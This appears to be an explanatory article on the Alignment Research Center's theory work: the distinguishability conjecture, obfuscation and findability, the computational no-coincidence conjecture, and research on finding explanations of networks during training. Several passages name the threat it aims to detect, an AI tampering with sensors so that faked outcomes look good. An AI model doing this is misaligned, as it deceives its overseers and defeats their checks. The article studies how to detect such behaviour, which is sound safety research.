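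A discriminator can exist even if no general method can find it. The Miller–Rabin test is a discriminator for the Fermat test, so one exists in that case. Whether a general method could derive a discriminator from the Fermat test remains open, because nobody has such a method.

A discriminator is useful to researchers studying a trained network only if they can find it in practice. Whether one exists still matters, because they can't find one that doesn't exist.

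Christiano agreed with the distinction but thought that findability, taken literally, was false. Suppose someone writes a program for A(x) OR B(x) and then obfuscates it so that nobody can recover A and B from the code. A discriminator exists that unscrambles the program and evaluates A and B, but the obfuscation makes it infeasible to find from the scrambled code.

The person who scrambled the program could easily have kept a record of how to unscramble it. Christiano therefore proposed a weaker form of findability, in which the algorithm also receives advice about M that is roughly no harder to learn than M itself. For a trained network, the advice could come from watching training. The Alignment Research Center plans to use this approach, according to its 2026 overview, by recording each new structure as training adds it. Its reason is that most cryptographers believe strong obfuscation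 is possible, and if a model's weights were obfuscated in this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

### Reasons for and against

The main evidence for the conjecture is that Christiano knew of no counterexample in 2022. Every case he had considered with two clearly distinct mechanisms had an efficient discriminator. It also seems odd that a difference inside a function could affect its output and yet be undetectable.

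But primality tests and determinants weaken this intuition. The result of the Fermat test depends on the factors of n, but the test never calculates them. Similarly, a non-zero determinant shows that it is possible to choose non-zero entries from a matrix, one from each row and column, without showing which entries they are. So structure can affect an output without appearing anywhere in the calculation. The conjecture requires that such structure always be detectable some other way.

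The conjecture also covers every function and has consequences for fields as different as number theory and neural networks. Claims this broad are usually false, and failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence when few people have looked. Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering with sensors. Because this estimate requires both conditions, he may have given a higher probability to the conjecture being true.

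A single counterexample would refute the general conjecture, but researchers might still be able to distinguish the mechanisms they care about. Benton expected that an efficient test would not always exist but hoped that one does for tampering, because otherwise nothing could distinguish good outcomes from faked ones. Christiano also considered making sensors so robust that fooling them is harder than doing the task honestly, which wouldn't require telling the mechanisms apart.

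### What counts as a distinct mechanism

Counterexamples are hard to look for without a definition of "distinct mechanisms". Christiano warned that people could explain away an awkward example by adjusting the categories.

A function from cryptography shows the problem. Let N be the product of two large primes, p and q, and consider numbers x that neither prime divides. The *Jacobi symbol* of x is 1 if x has the same remainder as some square number when divided by p and also when divided by q, or if it matches a square for neither prime. For N = 21 = 3 × 7, the number 4 matches a square for both primes and 5 matches for neither, so both have a Jacobi symbol of 1. Anyone can calculate the symbol quickly without knowing p and q, but cryptographers have long assumed that nobody can efficiently distinguish the two cases without them.

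This looks like a counterexample if the two cases are distinct mechanisms. Christiano treats primes and Carmichael numbers as passing the Fermat test through different mechanisms, even though the test never uses the factors of n. By that standard, the fast method for calculating the symbol doesn't have only one mechanism just because it never uses p and q separately.

Christiano suggested a less arbitrary standard. If an argument for why a function often outputs 1 has to treat two cases separately, there should be either an efficient way to distinguish the cases or a better argument that covers both. The Jacobi symbol has an argument that covers both cases. The symbol of a product is the product of the symbols, so exactly half of the eligible numbers have a symbol of 1. By this standard, the two cases are not separate mechanisms, and the example doesn't refute the conjecture. However, this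 standard is also informal, because nobody has defined what counts as a better argument.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states a precise, related conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. The conjecture builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

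Take a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing such an output, so the chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, this probability is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with this property probably has some structure that explains it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns final zeros into ones.

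The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is an efficient checking algorithm V, which receives a circuit C and a piece of advice π, such that:

- if P(C) is true, some reasonably short π makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers and most complexity theorists think is false. That equality would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof of this that anyone can check quickly. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers explain that the 99% version is much easier because V only has to detect structure that sets a circuit apart from typical random ones, and it may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. They also report that many theoretical computer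 scientists think even the 99% version is false.

An earlier version of the conjecture, about graphs with surprisingly many triangles, is true, but only because such graphs are too simple to be a serious test. ARC expects that the version for circuits, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so refuting one of them would also refute the original. This result doesn't show whether the conjecture is true.

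The no-coincidence conjecture is about why a whole circuit has a surprising property, whereas the distinguishability conjecture is about which mechanism produced one output. A proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would show that advice exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it distinguishes two mechanisms on a given input. A refutation would weaken the case for ARC's way of building discriminators, which starts from explanations. ARC writes that it might then stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. Discriminators could still exist, since a classifier can work without an explanation.

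### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a first step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. In their proposal, the surprising property is that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. This is surprising only if a random network gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs, much as a random function would, and they worked out when random networks do this.

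For very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights, the answer depends on the activation function σ, which each neuron applies to its input. The outputs for different inputs become nearly independent as layers are added if and only if σ is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution. For example, σ(z) = z² − 1 averages zero, and each layer squares the correlation between two inputs' activations, so 0.5 falls to 0.25, then 0.06, then 0.004. With σ(z) = z², which averages 1, a correlation k becomes (1 + 2k²)/3, so a correlation of 0.5 never changes. Tanh meets both conditions. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets them only if a constant is subtracted from its output.

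The result identifies a suitable kind of network for the conjecture but neither proves nor refutes it, and Dunbar and Aaronson take no side. If the conjecture is true and an accurate checking algorithm exists, they would count this as evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits could be common, and they would expect to find some inside AI models. Both the theorem and the conjecture concern random networks as a baseline, so applying either to trained networks needs further justification.

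### Finding explanations during training

The Alignment Research Center's later paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) returns to Benton's distinction. It proposes that every network has a short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as running it on random samples, in about the same time. Because the explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, the paper also proposes a "train and explain" version, in which an explaining algorithm gets the same random numbers as the training algorithm, so it can follow training step by step. The explaining algorithm must find the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time.

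This is close to Christiano's weaker form of findability, but a good estimate of an average wouldn't by itself show which mechanism acted on a given input.

Researchers disagree about how long it would take to find explanations. Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never used, and so take far longer than training did. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. Under the new plan, an explanation can take facts about the outside world as given, but it has to account for all of the network's own computation. He hopes that one explanation about as large as the network would be enough to answer typical questions about it, although a very specific question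 might need extra advice. Whether the network used computation A or B on a particular input could be such a question.

By late 2026, the distinguishability conjecture had no proof, no accepted counterexample and no precise statement. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano bases his limited hope of finding explanations on the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the phenomena they discovered by hand, so gradient descent might be able to explain what gradient descent discovers. This can take a long time, as with the Fermat test, where more than 300 years passed between Fermat's theorem and the Miller–Rabin test. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview says the group doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying a network's structure and using it to improve an estimate. According to the overview, good toy examples would probably be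 a major advance, and continued failure to find them would be a serious warning sign.
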